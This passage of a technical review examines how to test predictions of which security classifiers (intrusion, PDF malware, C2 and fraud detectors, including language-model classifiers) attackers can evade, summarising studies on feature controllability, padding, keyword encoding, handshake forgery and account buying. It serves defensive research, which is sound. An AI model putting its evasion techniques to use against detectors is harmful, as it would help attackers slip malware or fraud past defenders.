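1. The defender records the attacker's description, the feature scores, the predicted order of the models and the results that would count as failure.
2. An independent team receives the description of the attacker but not the scores. It can change anything about the real object that this attacker could change.
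3. The team spends the same effort on every model and checks that each altered attack still does its harm.
4. The defender extracts the features again from every successful evasion and records which ones changed.
5. The defender compares the predicted order of the models with the observed one.

The fourth step tests the labels directly. If an evasion works by shifting a feature that scored zero, that score is wrong, even if the models rank in the predicted order. The team should also run the unaltered attack several times, since features such as response times vary even when the attacker changes nothing.

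Equal effort is hard to achieve with transfer attacks because they tend to work better on models that resemble the surrogate. Li's attacks, built on XGBoost, succeeded against a small neural network at most 6.4% of the time on four of the five datasets. Li attributes this to poor transfer between the two designs, not to the network being hard to evade. A ranking of classifiers based on one surrogate may therefore partly reflect how closely each classifier resembles that surrogate.

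### Sample size and baselines

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely the two orders match. For *n* models, if *d* is the difference between a model's predicted and observed ranks and there are no ties, then:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Spearman's rank correlation (ρ) is 1 when the predicted and observed orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Five models have 120 possible orders. If the prediction were worthless and every order equally likely, a perfect match or a perfect reversal would occur in 2 of the 120, so a perfect match has a two-sided exact p-value of 0.017. Swapping two neighbouring models lowers ρ to 0.9 and raises the p-value to 0.083, so with five models only a perfect match supports the prediction at the usual 0.05 threshold. With four models, even a perfect match misses that threshold, while with ten, a correlation of about 0.65 is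 enough.

Li's main statistical test has a similar limit. On all five datasets, the attacks succeeded more often against language models than they did, on average, against two conventional models. The one-sided p-value is 0.031 (1/32), the lowest possible with five pairs. A two-sided test would have given 0.0625. Li's 27 language-model configurations aren't 27 independent systems, since they share five datasets.

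Retraining one design several times shows how noisy the results are, but it doesn't add independent systems. Zaro's convolutional network varied so much between training runs that its rank could depend on which run the defender tested. The defender should average several runs and count them as one model.

The prediction also has to beat simpler ones. In this invented example, rank 1 is the model that attackers evade most often. The ranking by reliance alone uses the share of each model's reliance that falls on its top five features, regardless of who controls them. The accuracy ranking puts the least accurate model first.

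| Ranking | A | B | C | D | E | F | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | |
| Predicted from exposure | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0.94 |
| Predicted from reliance alone | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 0.89 |
| Predicted from accuracy on unaltered data | 4 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 3 | −0.03 |

Exposure is clearly a better predictor than accuracy, with only one neighbouring pair swapped. Reliance alone does almost as well, with two pairs swapped, so this test gives little reason to think that the controllability scores added anything.

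### Conserved features in PDF malware

Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) trained detectors of malicious PDF files to resist attacks on feature rows, then attacked them with altered files. Their paper, *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, is the closest study of whether feature-space attacks can substitute for real ones.

Two of the detectors, SL2013 and Hidost, record which paths appear in a PDF's internal structure, using 6,087 and 961 features respectively. The third, PDFRate, uses 135 features of the file's content and metadata, such as keyword counts. Tong and colleagues tested one version of PDFRate that uses the original numbers and another that records only whether each is zero.

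The main attack, EvadeML, randomly inserts, deletes and swaps parts of a malicious PDF, keeps the most promising variants and repeats this for up to 20 generations. A sandbox, an isolated computer that opens each variant and records what it does, checks that the variant is still malicious. The robustness figure is the share of 100 malicious test files for which EvadeML found no working evasion.

Tong and colleagues hardened the detectors by attacking them, adding the altered examples to the training data, retraining, and repeating. One group of detectors trained on EvadeML's files and another on edited feature rows. A third also trained on edited rows, but the edits couldn't change conserved features. An attacker can't change a conserved feature in isolation without destroying the file's malicious function.

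To find the conserved features, they deleted each part of a malicious PDF in turn and ran the result in the sandbox. If the file was still malicious, the feature for that part was not conserved. They replaced each remaining part with one from a harmless file and tested again. To combine the results across files, they dropped a feature if the number of files that could do without it was at least three times the number that needed it.

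SL2013 had 8 conserved features, Hidost had 7, and the yes-or-no version of PDFRate had 4. Several concern JavaScript, including code that runs when the file opens. Others, such as the presence of pages, are common in harmless files too. A standard statistical method that also selected 8 features for SL2013 picked only 3 of the conserved ones. The features that best separate malicious files from harmless ones may reflect attackers' laziness, such as leaving out the author's name, and are easy to change.

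| Detector | Original | Trained on EvadeML | Trained on edited rows | Edited rows, conserved features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 96% | 62% | 87% |
| Hidost | 2% | 98% | 70% | 100% |
| PDFRate, numbers | 2% | 96% | 100% | Not defined |
| PDFRate, yes or no | 100% | Not needed | 100% | 100% |

For the two structural detectors, ordinary feature-space attacks were a poor substitute for real ones. After SL2013 was trained on edited rows, EvadeML still got 38 of the 100 files past it. Holding a handful of features fixed closed most or all of the gap. For PDFRate with numeric features, edited rows worked well without this correction, although the trained detector caught noticeably fewer malicious files when the false-alarm rate had to be very low.

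The choice of fixed features affected the classifiers differently. When Tong and colleagues fixed only the JavaScript-related features, which an expert might have chosen, SL2013's robustness rose from 87% to 100%, while Hidost's fell from 100% to 53%. A defender therefore can't assume that a plausible list of features is good enough.

These results are also partly circular, because the procedure for finding conserved features uses the same sandbox and the same kinds of edits as EvadeML. Five further attacks provide a more independent test. Detectors trained on EvadeML did badly against several of them, and in most cases had 0% robustness against one called MalGAN. Detectors trained with conserved features fixed had 100% robustness against MalGAN. However, MalGAN only edited feature rows. Tong and colleagues count it as realizable because it only adds features, which an attacker could do by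 adding objects to the file.

Another attack was designed specifically to defeat PDFRate's conserved features. It encoded keywords such as "JavaScript" in a form that PDF readers could decode but PDFRate's feature extractor could not, which removed the features while preserving the malicious function. A detector using only the conserved features dropped to 0%, while one that used all the features, and had been trained with the conserved ones fixed, stayed at 98%. So a feature can be essential to an attack and still be easy to hide from the software that measures it.

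The study tested training methods, not predictions of which model attackers would evade most often. It also defines conserved features only for yes-or-no values, so the procedure doesn't apply directly to byte counts or payment amounts.

Later work on malware found mixed results from training on edited rows. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022), this training failed to protect a malware detector from a realistic attack, even when the edits respected domain constraints and the training had four times the budget. The realistic attack changed features in different directions from the edits, so the training had not covered the weaknesses it exploited.

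*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) found that for Android malware, even training on realizable examples doesn't always improve robustness, and that the benefit depends on the type of model, the features and the training settings. It also recommends measuring improvement against the model's original robustness. For example, the yes-or-no version of PDFRate in the last row of the table above already resisted every EvadeML attack before training, so its 100% afterward is no evidence that the training worked.

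### What real attackers do

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that research concentrates on sophisticated attacks while real attackers mostly use simple ones. Their evidence includes web pages that a commercial phishing detector marked as uncertain in July 2022. They looked through about 4,600 of these pages to find 100 that seemed designed to confuse the detector. The most common tactics were changing the style of the impersonated company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) and cropping (20).

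None of this requires access to a model, but Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove how the attackers made the pages. Their sample also includes only pages that left the detector uncertain, so it would miss any attack that made the detector confident that a page was harmless.

A classifier is usually one part of a larger system. To post spam on Facebook, an attacker has to get past checks for automation, fake or stolen accounts and unusual activity before the content classifier matters. A blocked attacker usually can't tell which check was responsible, so it's hard to learn from repeated attempts.

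Even when attackers can query a detector freely, the number of queries can be a poor measure of their effort. In a 2021 contest, four teams got all ten of their phishing pages past seven detectors. The winning team of two made 320 queries and finished on day 42. The third-place team was one person, who made 608 queries and finished on day 12. The fourth team made 9,982 queries, probably automated with little human effort.

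*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to intrusion detection. Outsiders don't have the model's gradients and normally can't query it, so the most practical attacks are blind changes that require no knowledge of the model. Nasr and colleagues agree that gradient attacks are rarely the easiest option, but present Magika as a case where an attacker should use one. Google had published Magika with the same parameters Gmail used, so anyone could compute its gradients.

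Keeping the parameters secret made the attack less successful but did not stop it. With 10 bytes changed, the success rate fell from 90% to 35% when Nasr and colleagues built the attack on a separately trained copy. Training more copies recovered much of that loss. Google has since deployed a hardened version, against which a well-resourced attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The Gmail attack is a demonstration by researchers and does not show that criminals work this way.

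The test attack should match the attacker's access to the model. For a private intrusion detector, the independent team could start with padding and delays at several fixed levels, chosen without looking at the model. If the model or a close copy is public, the team should also use gradients or another optimised search. The team should report results for the two kinds of attack separately, because a prediction may rank models correctly for one and not the other.

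Bostani and colleagues warn that an attacker with full knowledge of the model doesn't always produce the worst case. Zaro's convolutional network, for example, did slightly worse against an attacker who only queried it. To estimate the worst case, the team should run several attacks and count a case as evaded if any of them succeeds. At least one attack should use a different method from the one that measured reliance, because a shared method would by itself produce some agreement between the reliance measurement and the attack results.

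## Compare predictions with attacks on intrusion detectors

A detector that reads only features attackers can't change should resist evasion. Detectors should be easier to evade when attackers can change many of their features, and harder to evade when they also read a separate source of data. Researchers have tested each of these predictions with attacks, mostly by editing feature rows. The main exception is one of elShehaby and Matrawy's tests of the Perturb-ability Score (PS), which altered recorded packets.

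### Features that published attacks change

elShehaby and Matrawy compared their scores with other researchers' attacks. They went through eight papers whose attacks change traffic rather than feature rows, and listed the features in UNSW-NB15 and the improved CIC-IDS-2018 that each attack could alter. The attacks delay packets, pad them, split their contents, send duplicates or inject dummy packets. Most of the listed features are in the high class, and a smaller number are in the medium class. The gaps between the client's packets, the lengths of those packets and the sizes of their payloads come up repeatedly. elShehaby and Matrawy call these features the "usual suspects" and advise researchers to watch them whether or not they adopt PS.

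This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the people who designed the scores also compiled the list. They relied on the papers' descriptions and their own knowledge of the field rather than running the attacks and comparing feature rows. A mistaken belief about what a client can change would therefore probably affect both the scores and the list.

The list does help to check Li's labels. It includes the bytes that a server returns and the time a TCP connection takes to set up, both of which Li calls uncontrollable in UNSW-NB15. Li's label looks wrong for the setup time, because that time includes the wait for a final acknowledgement from the client. A client can therefore lengthen it by delaying the acknowledgement, although it can't remove the delay caused by the server and the network.

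### Detection without the high-scoring features

elShehaby and Matrawy tested three ways of keeping a detector from reading features that attackers can easily change:

- Option A drops the features and trains the model on the rest.
- Option B1 keeps the columns but fills them with a constant, such as the training average, both in training and in use.
- Option B2 fills them with the constant only in use, so the defender doesn't have to retrain the model.

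elShehaby and Matrawy applied each option to four models: a small neural network, a linear support vector machine (SVM, which separates the classes with a weighted sum), a random forest and a convolutional network. UNSW-NB15 and CIC-IDS-2018 come as tables of features. The third dataset, MCFP, contains packet captures of malware and harmless traffic, from which they extracted the features themselves. The table gives the lowest and highest F1 among the four models on unaltered traffic, with only the low class in use.

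| Dataset | All features | Option A | Option B1 | Option B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.954–0.961 | 0.954–0.959 | 0.954–0.959 | 0.941–0.953 |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 0.999–1.000 | 0.999–1.000 | 0.999–1.000 | 0.975–0.990 |
| MCFP | 0.985–1.000 | 0.989–1.000 | 0.984–1.000 | 0.442–0.980 |

Dropping the features, or masking them in both training and use, barely reduced performance. elShehaby and Matrawy suggest that intrusion detectors may use more features than necessary. That fits El-Mahmoud and colleagues' finding that classifiers retrained on 10% to 15% of the columns lost little accuracy.

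Part of the explanation may be specific to these datasets. To get more information from the low class, elShehaby and Matrawy converted each destination address into a region and each destination port into an application. If most attacks in a test network went to machines in one region, a model could do well by recognizing the region. They argue that using regions instead of raw addresses reduces this risk. Recognizing regions can't explain the MCFP results, because they left addresses out of that test.

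Accuracy can fall much further when fewer features remain. The five-feature language models in *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* lost 7 to 14 percentage points. Keeping the features that depend on attacker-controlled ones would have preserved more information, but attacks had a small, consistent effect when those features were left in.

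Option B2 is riskier because the model learned to use features that it no longer receives. On MCFP, the SVM's recall on malicious flows fell from 99.7% to 30.6% without any attack. Adjusting its threshold and class weights, among other repairs, raised its F1 on malicious traffic from 0.44 to 0.82. A defender could anticipate such a failure by measuring how much the model relies on high-class features before masking them.

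### Padding in recorded packets

For the attack on packets, elShehaby and Matrawy used code that Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi published in 2024. The code adds a few random bytes to the payloads of TCP or UDP packets, keeps each packet within the maximum length and recalculates its checksum (a number used to detect transmission errors). The attacker knows nothing about the model and can't query it. elShehaby and Matrawy ran the code on the MCFP captures, then extracted the features again with the original tool.

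| Model | TCP success before | UDP success before | Success after A, B1 or B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SVM | 22.5% | 39.4% | 0% |
| Random forest | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Convolutional network | 0% | 38.4% | 0% |

Five of the eight attacks failed without any defence, so only three results could improve. Those three still show that removing the high and medium classes was enough to stop a padding attack that had worked.

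The results before the defence are more informative about prediction. Attack success ranged from 0% to 39.4% across the four models. PS alone couldn't have predicted which models would fail, because all four read the same features, with the same scores. Accuracy on unaltered traffic doesn't explain the difference either. The convolutional network had an F1 of 0.9990 and the other neural network 0.9995, yet UDP padding worked 38.4% of the time on one and never on the other.

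Zeros after the defence are expected if padding changes only features that the defender has removed, because the model then receives the same row as before and must give the same answer. The test could still have exposed a mistake in the labels if padding had changed one of the remaining features enough to flip a decision. It found none, but padding is only one kind of change, and the attack used little of it.

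Recorded traffic also limits the test because the server's packets stay the same when a request is padded. A real server might send a longer reply or reject the request, so the test can't show that attackers have no influence over server-side features. It also can't show that malware would still work with random bytes added to its messages. elShehaby and Matrawy place this attack in their most practical category, for changes that preserve the attack's purpose, but confirming that the purpose is preserved would require sending the padded messages to the program that has to read them.

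The result supports removing features that padding changes, but without a comparison with other ways of removing features, it doesn't show that PS chooses them better than a simpler rule would. Dropping only the features that describe packet length and data volume might have stopped the same attack, and so might dropping an equal number at random.

### Attacks on rows from UNSW-NB15

elShehaby and Matrawy also tested option B2 against two attacks that edit feature rows, using code and models from Alhussien and colleagues. One attack estimates the model's gradient by querying it, and its target was an ensemble of decision trees. The other calculates the gradient directly and looks for the smallest change that works, and its target was a neural network. Both had to keep values within valid ranges and preserve some of the relationships between features.

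| Attack and target | Before | After masking | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated gradient, trees | 19.79% | 0% | 0.81% |
| Exact gradient, neural network | 59.70% | 0% | 3.89% |

The figures before and after masking come from 4,533 test flows, and those for adversarial training (adding altered examples to the training data) come from 2,110. Masking the high class, either alone or together with the medium class, reduced the success of both attacks to zero. Accuracy and F1 stayed above 0.99.

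A result of exactly zero for both attacks suggests that masking undid all or nearly all of their changes. Alhussien and colleagues' rules also specify which features an attack may change. If all of those features are in the high class, the attack has to fail, so the test is circular.

elShehaby and Matrawy argue that resisting attacks on feature rows implies resisting attacks on real traffic, because real traffic allows fewer changes. As with Pierazzi and colleagues' proof, that requires correct limits and a complete search. Neither condition has support here. The rules may freeze a feature that real attackers can change, and the search stopped after at most 80 iterations. The edited rows weren't all realistic either, since 25% of the neural network attack's results didn't look like valid traffic.

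Adversarial training did almost as well as masking, but generating the altered examples took 40 to 44 minutes for each attack. elShehaby and Matrawy also note that this training protects mainly against the attacks it includes, whereas no attacker can exploit a feature that the model ignores. That advantage depends on correct labels, and a few wrong ones could matter, because Sheatsley and colleagues found that changing five randomly chosen features gave attacks a success rate of about 50%. elShehaby and Matrawy reply that their defences would probably leave an attacker fewer than five changeable features, and that Sheatsley and colleagues edited dataset rows rather than network traffic.

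All of these tests use PS to decide which features a model may read, so they check the boundaries between the classes more than the scores within them. They treat a feature with a score of 0.6 the same as one with 0.8, and therefore can't show whether the higher score means easier evasion.

### The same altered rows against different models

In a July 2026 transfer experiment, Li tested every model on the same altered rows. Li used an XGBoost surrogate to create them, changing only features an attacker can control directly. The experiment used more than 500,000 rows from five datasets.

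The targets included seven language models with about 4 to 32 billion parameters. They received each flow as a short text listing its protocol, duration, byte counts and other features, and output a label. Li kept only the 27 combinations of model and dataset with a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each class) of at least 0.45 on unaltered traffic. The two conventional targets were LightGBM and a small neural network.

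The success rates below are for an attack that estimates the surrogate's gradient one feature at a time. They are averages over changes of 1% to 50% of each feature's range.

| Dataset | Direct features | Language models | LightGBM | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 49% | 28.6% | 32.0% | 0.9% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 37% | 29.3% | 32.7% | 6.4% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 56% | 69.1% | 47.8% | 22.2% |
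| RT-IoT2022 | 33% | 54.0% | 7.5% | 1.4% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 30% | 30.8% | 44.1% | 3.9% |

Language models were 7.2 times as vulnerable as LightGBM on RT-IoT2022 and 1.4 times as vulnerable on CIC-IDS-2018, but on HIKARI-2021 LightGBM was 1.43 times as vulnerable as the language models. On the other two datasets, both kinds of model were similarly vulnerable. Nobody could have predicted these differences from a list of the features that the attacker controlled.

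On RT-IoT2022, the success rate also varied among the seven language models, from 42% to 71%. A defender who replaced one model with another would have to estimate the new model's resistance, even if the traffic and features stayed the same.

Retraining can also change the outcome. Li added altered examples to LightGBM's training data until they made up a quarter of it. On HIKARI-2021, this reduced the attack's success rate from 32.9% to zero without lowering F1 on unaltered traffic. Both before and after retraining, the attacker could change the same 25 features by up to 5% of each feature's range. The test used the same kind of attack as the retraining, so another kind might succeed more often.

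Rounding feature values, a less demanding defence, helped LightGBM but barely helped the language models. Rounding to steps of 5% of each feature's range reduced the attack success rate against LightGBM on RT-IoT2022 from 14.8% to 5.9%. It reduced successful attacks by only 6.8% for one language model on the same dataset, and increased them by 14% for another on HIKARI-2021. A defence that limits how precisely an attacker can set a feature may therefore need testing on each type of model.

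### How firm the comparison is

The ratio of 7.2 depends heavily on the attack, although the broad pattern holds under another one. Li also used a method that estimates the gradient by trying random combinations of changes. On RT-IoT2022, it succeeded 21% of the time against LightGBM and, averaging Li's results, about 54% of the time against the seven language models, a ratio of about 2.6. With this method, the ratio on CIC-IDS-2018 falls from 1.4 to about 1.1, and LightGBM is about twice as vulnerable as the language models on HIKARI-2021.

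The choice of surrogate also matters. The surrogate, XGBoost, gave the same label as LightGBM for 93% of flows on RT-IoT2022, but it agreed with language models on only 25% to 68% of flows across the datasets. This agreement should have helped the attack on LightGBM, so it can't explain why LightGBM resisted so well on RT-IoT2022. On HIKARI-2021, where XGBoost and LightGBM agreed on 90% of flows, it may explain part of LightGBM's greater vulnerability.

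Li repeated some attacks on language models with two other surrogates, a neural network and logistic regression. Over eight combinations of model and dataset, the average success rates were 50.1% with XGBoost, 49.6% with the neural network and 50.5% with logistic regression. However, against one language model on RT-IoT2022, the rate was 59.4% with XGBoost but 40.4% with logistic regression. Li did not repeat the comparison for LightGBM, so its ranking against the language models could still depend on the surrogate.

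Some of the language models' errors may have little to do with the attacker's control over traffic. On RT-IoT2022, changes of at most 1% of each feature's range succeeded 46.6% of the time. Li suggests that a small change in a number can alter several of the text fragments a language model processes. Fractional packet counts may account for other errors, since Li tested rounding only on NSL-KDD. Li also counted any answer that matched no label as a misclassification, but an operator might send such an answer to an analyst instead of letting the traffic through.

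LightGBM's results are also a reason not to treat tree ensembles as safe in general. Zaro's two ensembles resisted changes to 42 features almost completely, but Li's attacks on 25 features succeeded 44.1% of the time against LightGBM on HIKARI-2021. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Li's include harmless flows and the two experiments measure changes on different scales. They do show that the type of model and the number of changeable features are not enough to predict how well a classifier will resist attack.

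### The share of direct features

The share of directly controllable features does not consistently predict which datasets have higher attack success rates. While CIC-IDS-2018 has both the largest share and the highest success rate for all three kinds of target, the other datasets don't follow this pattern. For example, RT-IoT2022 has a smaller share than NSL-KDD, but attacks on its language models succeeded almost twice as often.

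Spearman's rank correlation between the share of direct features and the success rate is 0.1 for language models and 0.3 for both LightGBM and the neural network. Using the number of direct features instead of their share gives −0.1 for language models and −0.7 for LightGBM. With five datasets, only a perfect match between the two rankings would be convincing, so these figures illustrate the problem but can't establish a relationship.

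The datasets differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of the share. They have between three and ten classes, and a different set of language models met Li's accuracy requirement on each. A better test would use one dataset and one model, and vary which features the attacker may change.

Li's test of language models against conventional ones gives a p-value of 0.031, the lowest possible with only five pairs. The conventional average also includes the small neural network, which attacks built on XGBoost rarely fooled, so the test provides little evidence about how language models compare with LightGBM.

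### Forging two sources of data

A detector may be harder to evade if it combines features that an attacker has to change separately. *Multi-View Fusion for Encrypted C2 Detection* (Nguyen-Huu, Phan and Nguyen-An, 2026) tested this on command-and-control traffic, which attackers use to direct malware on infected machines. The study used 62 traffic captures from infections involving Cobalt Strike, a commercial security-testing tool that criminals also use. The captures contain 17,577 encrypted connections, 55.1% of them to known command-and-control servers.

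One set of 67 flow features describes packet sizes and timing and how regularly the infected machine contacts each server. Another set of 16 features describes the TLS handshake, the largely readable exchange in which client and server agree on how to encrypt a connection. A random forest using the flow features had an F1 of 0.856, and the best combination of the two sets reached 0.878.

The attacker in this study runs the command-and-control server and configures the malware, so they control both ends of the connection. Changing the handshake takes minutes because it requires only new settings and a free certificate. Disguising the flow requires adding irregular pauses, padding and extra traffic, which make the channel slower and less reliable.

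To simulate forgery, Nguyen-Huu and colleagues replaced the feature values of malicious connections with values from randomly chosen harmless ones. They did not replace TCP flag counts or durations, which they considered harder to change. Forging the flow features reduced the flow detector's F1 from 0.856 to 0.077. This attack doesn't change the number of false alarms, so the share of malicious connections the detector caught must have fallen from about 88% to roughly 5%.

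A large drop was almost certain, because a detector given values copied from harmless connections can use little except the unchanged features to identify an attack. The experiment therefore shows that flag counts and durations alone could not expose the malicious traffic. It does not show that a real attacker could copy harmless traffic so well. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues describe the result as an upper bound on the attacker's power and acknowledge that some combinations of values may match no real connection.

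Forging one source did not affect the detector that used only the other. The combined detector kept some of its ability to detect malicious connections when the attacker forged only one source, but forging both reduced its F1 to about 0.07. A rule that called every connection malicious would score 0.711, but only because more than half of the connections in the dataset are malicious. That rule would be useless on an ordinary network, so the comparison makes the detector look worse than it is.

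Nguyen-Huu and colleagues estimate that an attacker must forge 15 features against a detector that reads only the handshake, and 54 against one that also reads flow features. By subtraction, a detector that reads only flow features requires the attacker to forge 39. Adding the handshake to that detector adds 15 features, but an attacker can change those in minutes. The benefit of a second source therefore depends on which one the defender already has, and counting features is a poor substitute for estimating the effort each change takes.

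The detector was also far from ready for deployment. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the version trained on both sets of features caught only 13.2% of malicious connections before an attacker disguised any of them. Another version, which averaged the scores of separate models, caught none. The F1 of 0.856 comes from a more permissive threshold, which would produce too many false alarms on a large network. An estimate of resistance should use the threshold the defender will set, because a strict threshold can leave few detected attacks for an attacker to disguise.

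### AURORA and the meaning of a realistic change

AURORA is an open-source program that attacks a classifier several times and combines the results into a score from 0 to 100. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, designed it to discount attacks that succeed only by producing implausible rows. The score is:

robustness = 100 − (*T* + *M* + *D*) / 3

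*T* is the percentage of malicious cases that the attack causes the classifier to assign to a chosen class, such as harmless. *M* is the percentage of all predictions that change, and *D* is the percentage of accuracy lost. AURORA reduces *T* and *M* when the altered rows are too far from the originals, and adds a further penalty for invalid categories.

Silva and colleagues tried it on CatBoost, another ensemble of decision trees, trained on an intrusion dataset called GeNIS. The model used four features: the bytes sent by the client, the longest gap between the client's packets, the protocol and the connection state. Its accuracy was 99.74%.

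They ran four attacks that need no access to the model's gradients, each in two versions. One version was meant to cause any error, and the other to make malicious flows look harmless. The program computes a standard score, which averages the results of all the attacks, and a worst-case score, which uses the most effective attack for each measure.

| Attacks used | Standard score | Worst-case score |
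|---|---|---|
| Rows kept valid | 65 | 13 |
| No restrictions | 83 | 73 |

The model looks more robust against unrestricted attacks. One of them made it classify every malicious flow as harmless, but it did so by putting values as large as 247,739 in columns that can contain only 0 or 1. AURORA therefore lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to 0.14%. Silva and colleagues warn that the model's high robustness score reflects unsuitable attacks and shouldn't reassure anyone.

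A related problem is that adding an attack that doesn't work raises the standard score. One of the four attacks found no evasion. Recalculating from the published results without that attack lowers the score from 65 to about 54, which moves the model from AURORA's "robust" category to "moderately robust". The worst-case score doesn't change, so it is safer for comparing models.

AURORA checks whether a row has a valid format, but not whether an attacker could produce it. Its distance measure adds 2 for each category switched. The most effective attack, A2PM, got 84.5% of malicious flows classified as harmless, with a typical distance of 2.04. The typical evasion therefore switched the protocol or the connection state and barely changed the two numerical features. Switching both categories adds 4, just below the limit of about 4.03 at which AURORA begins to discount an attack.

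PS gives both of those categories a score of zero. A defender following option A would drop the byte count and the packet gap but keep the protocol and the connection state, the features that AURORA's most effective attack relied on. No run limited the attacker to the byte count and the packet gap, so the worst-case score of 13 doesn't show how the model would perform against an attacker who could change only the features that PS rates as open.

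PS may be too strict about the connection state. Many clients can end a connection abruptly or leave it unfinished, which would change the recorded state but not the protocol. Whether an attack still works then depends on what it has left to send or receive. A defender could test this by running each attack with different ways of closing the connection, then checking the recorded state and whether the attack achieved its purpose.

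## Compare predictions with attacks on fraud detectors

Fraud should be easier to predict than evasion of an intrusion detector, because fraudsters want money and many of the changes they make have a market price. But researchers have mostly used estimates of attacker control to build attacks or defences, without checking whether the estimates were right. The clearest exception is a method that predicts how much undetected fraud each customer would suffer, but it was tested on simulated fraud.

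### What fraudsters can change, and at what price

*FRAUDability* (Doytshman, Momiyama and colleagues, 2023) considers a thief who has taken over a customer's account at an online shop. The thief directly controls the amount, item type and time of a purchase. Other fraudsters open or buy accounts, so they can also choose an account's age.

| Feature | Thief in a stolen account | Fraudster with purchased accounts |
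|---|---|---|
| Amount and timing | Direct | Direct |
| Merchant or type of item | Direct, if the goods are easy to resell | Direct, unless the scheme needs a particular seller |
| Device | Direct, but imitating the owner's device takes effort | Direct |
| Account age | Fixed, and often favourable | Direct, at a price |
| Account history | Slow | Slow, unless it comes with the account |
| Scores based on other customers' records | Mostly uncontrollable | Mostly uncontrollable |

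The last row includes the suspicion scores that the Chinese shopping platform Taobao computes by following links between buyers and items in past purchases. A fraudster can add purchases to those records but doesn't control what other customers do.

Account age shows how a market can change a feature's label. A fraudster can get an older account immediately by buying one. *Robust Fraud Transaction Detection* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that accounts about six months old sell for around $42, compared with $21 for new ones. Without that market, a fraudster would have to wait for an account to age, so its age would look like something they could influence only slowly.

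Whether the older account is worth buying depends on the size of the fraud. Suppose it raises the chance that a fraud succeeds from 10% to 30%. The extra $21 is then worth paying for a $200 fraud, where the expected gain rises by $40, but not for a $100 fraud, where it rises by only $20. If the fraudster can use the account several times before the platform closes it, the cost per fraud falls. Changes with no market price can also cost money. For example, a thief who lowers a payment from $200 to $150 to avoid an alarm gives up $50.

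Tan and colleagues offer some evidence that fraudsters respond to prices. According to statistics from the payment platform they worked with, over 60% of fraudsters gave up buying new accounts when accounts became more expensive. The paper doesn't say how far prices rose or how the platform counted fraudsters, and some of those who stopped buying may have switched to stolen accounts. Higher prices plausibly deter some fraudsters, but a defender couldn't use this figure to work out how many a given price rise would deter.

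### A game between the detector and the fraudster

Tan and colleagues built these costs into a detector called GAMER. It randomly hides some features from the model, so a fraudster who pays to falsify a feature may waste money.

To decide how often to use each feature, they describe a game with two players. Let *C* be the cost of falsifying a feature and Δ*U* the extra profit from doing so when the detector uses that feature. If the detector uses it with probability *p*, falsifying it brings in *p*Δ*U* on average and always costs *C*. The detector chooses *p* so that the two are equal:

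*p* = min(1, *C*/Δ*U*)

This is the detector's strategy in an equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The detector uses a feature with probability 1 if falsifying it costs the attacker more than it earns. The formula treats every feature as a separate game, although one purchased account may improve several features at once.

In the paper's example, a successful fraud pays $50 and falsifying the only feature costs $4. The table gives the fraudster's average profit per attempt.

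| | Fraudster falsifies the feature | Fraudster leaves it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Detector ignores the feature | $8.50 | $12.50 |
| Detector uses the feature | $14.80 | $10.36 |

If the detector always used the feature, the fraudster would falsify it and make $14.80. If the detector never used it, the fraudster would leave it alone and make $12.50. Using it about 47% of the time holds the fraudster to about $11.48 whichever choice they make. (Tan and colleagues give 45% and $11.34, which don't quite follow from their own payoffs.)

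GAMER runs two models on each transaction. The Completer uses all the features, and the Selector uses each feature with its own probability *p*. If the Completer's answer is fraud, GAMER keeps it, since a fraudster wouldn't falsify a transaction to make it look fraudulent. Otherwise, if the two models' scores differ by more than a threshold set from the training data, GAMER treats the transaction as falsified and uses the Selector's answer. If they don't, it uses the Completer's.

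### Simulated fraudsters with known costs

Tan and colleagues first tested GAMER on public datasets against a simulated fraudster with a fixed budget. They compared it with an ordinary neural network and four kinds of adversarial training. The table gives F1 scores under attack.

| Dataset and budget | Ordinary model | Best adversarial training | GAMER |
|---|---|---|---|
| CreditCard, 100 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
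| CreditCard, 500 | 0.28 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| IEEE-CIS, 20 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| IEEE-CIS, 100 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

GAMER came first every time, but the simulation gave it the fraudster's exact costs, which no real defender has. Tan and colleagues assigned each feature a random cost between about 1 and 30, then used the same costs for the fraudster and for GAMER. The test therefore couldn't show whether anyone can estimate such costs.

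Tan and colleagues also tested GAMER with incorrect feature costs. In the most extreme version, each cost could be anything from zero to about ten times the true one, yet average F1 fell by only 6.5%. They take this as a sign that GAMER tolerates errors in the costs, but it may equally mean that the costs contribute little and that most of the benefit comes from hiding features at random. GAMER's results against attacks that ignored costs also support the second explanation. Under one of these attacks, its F1 on IEEE-CIS was 0.64, compared with 0.03 for the ordinary model.

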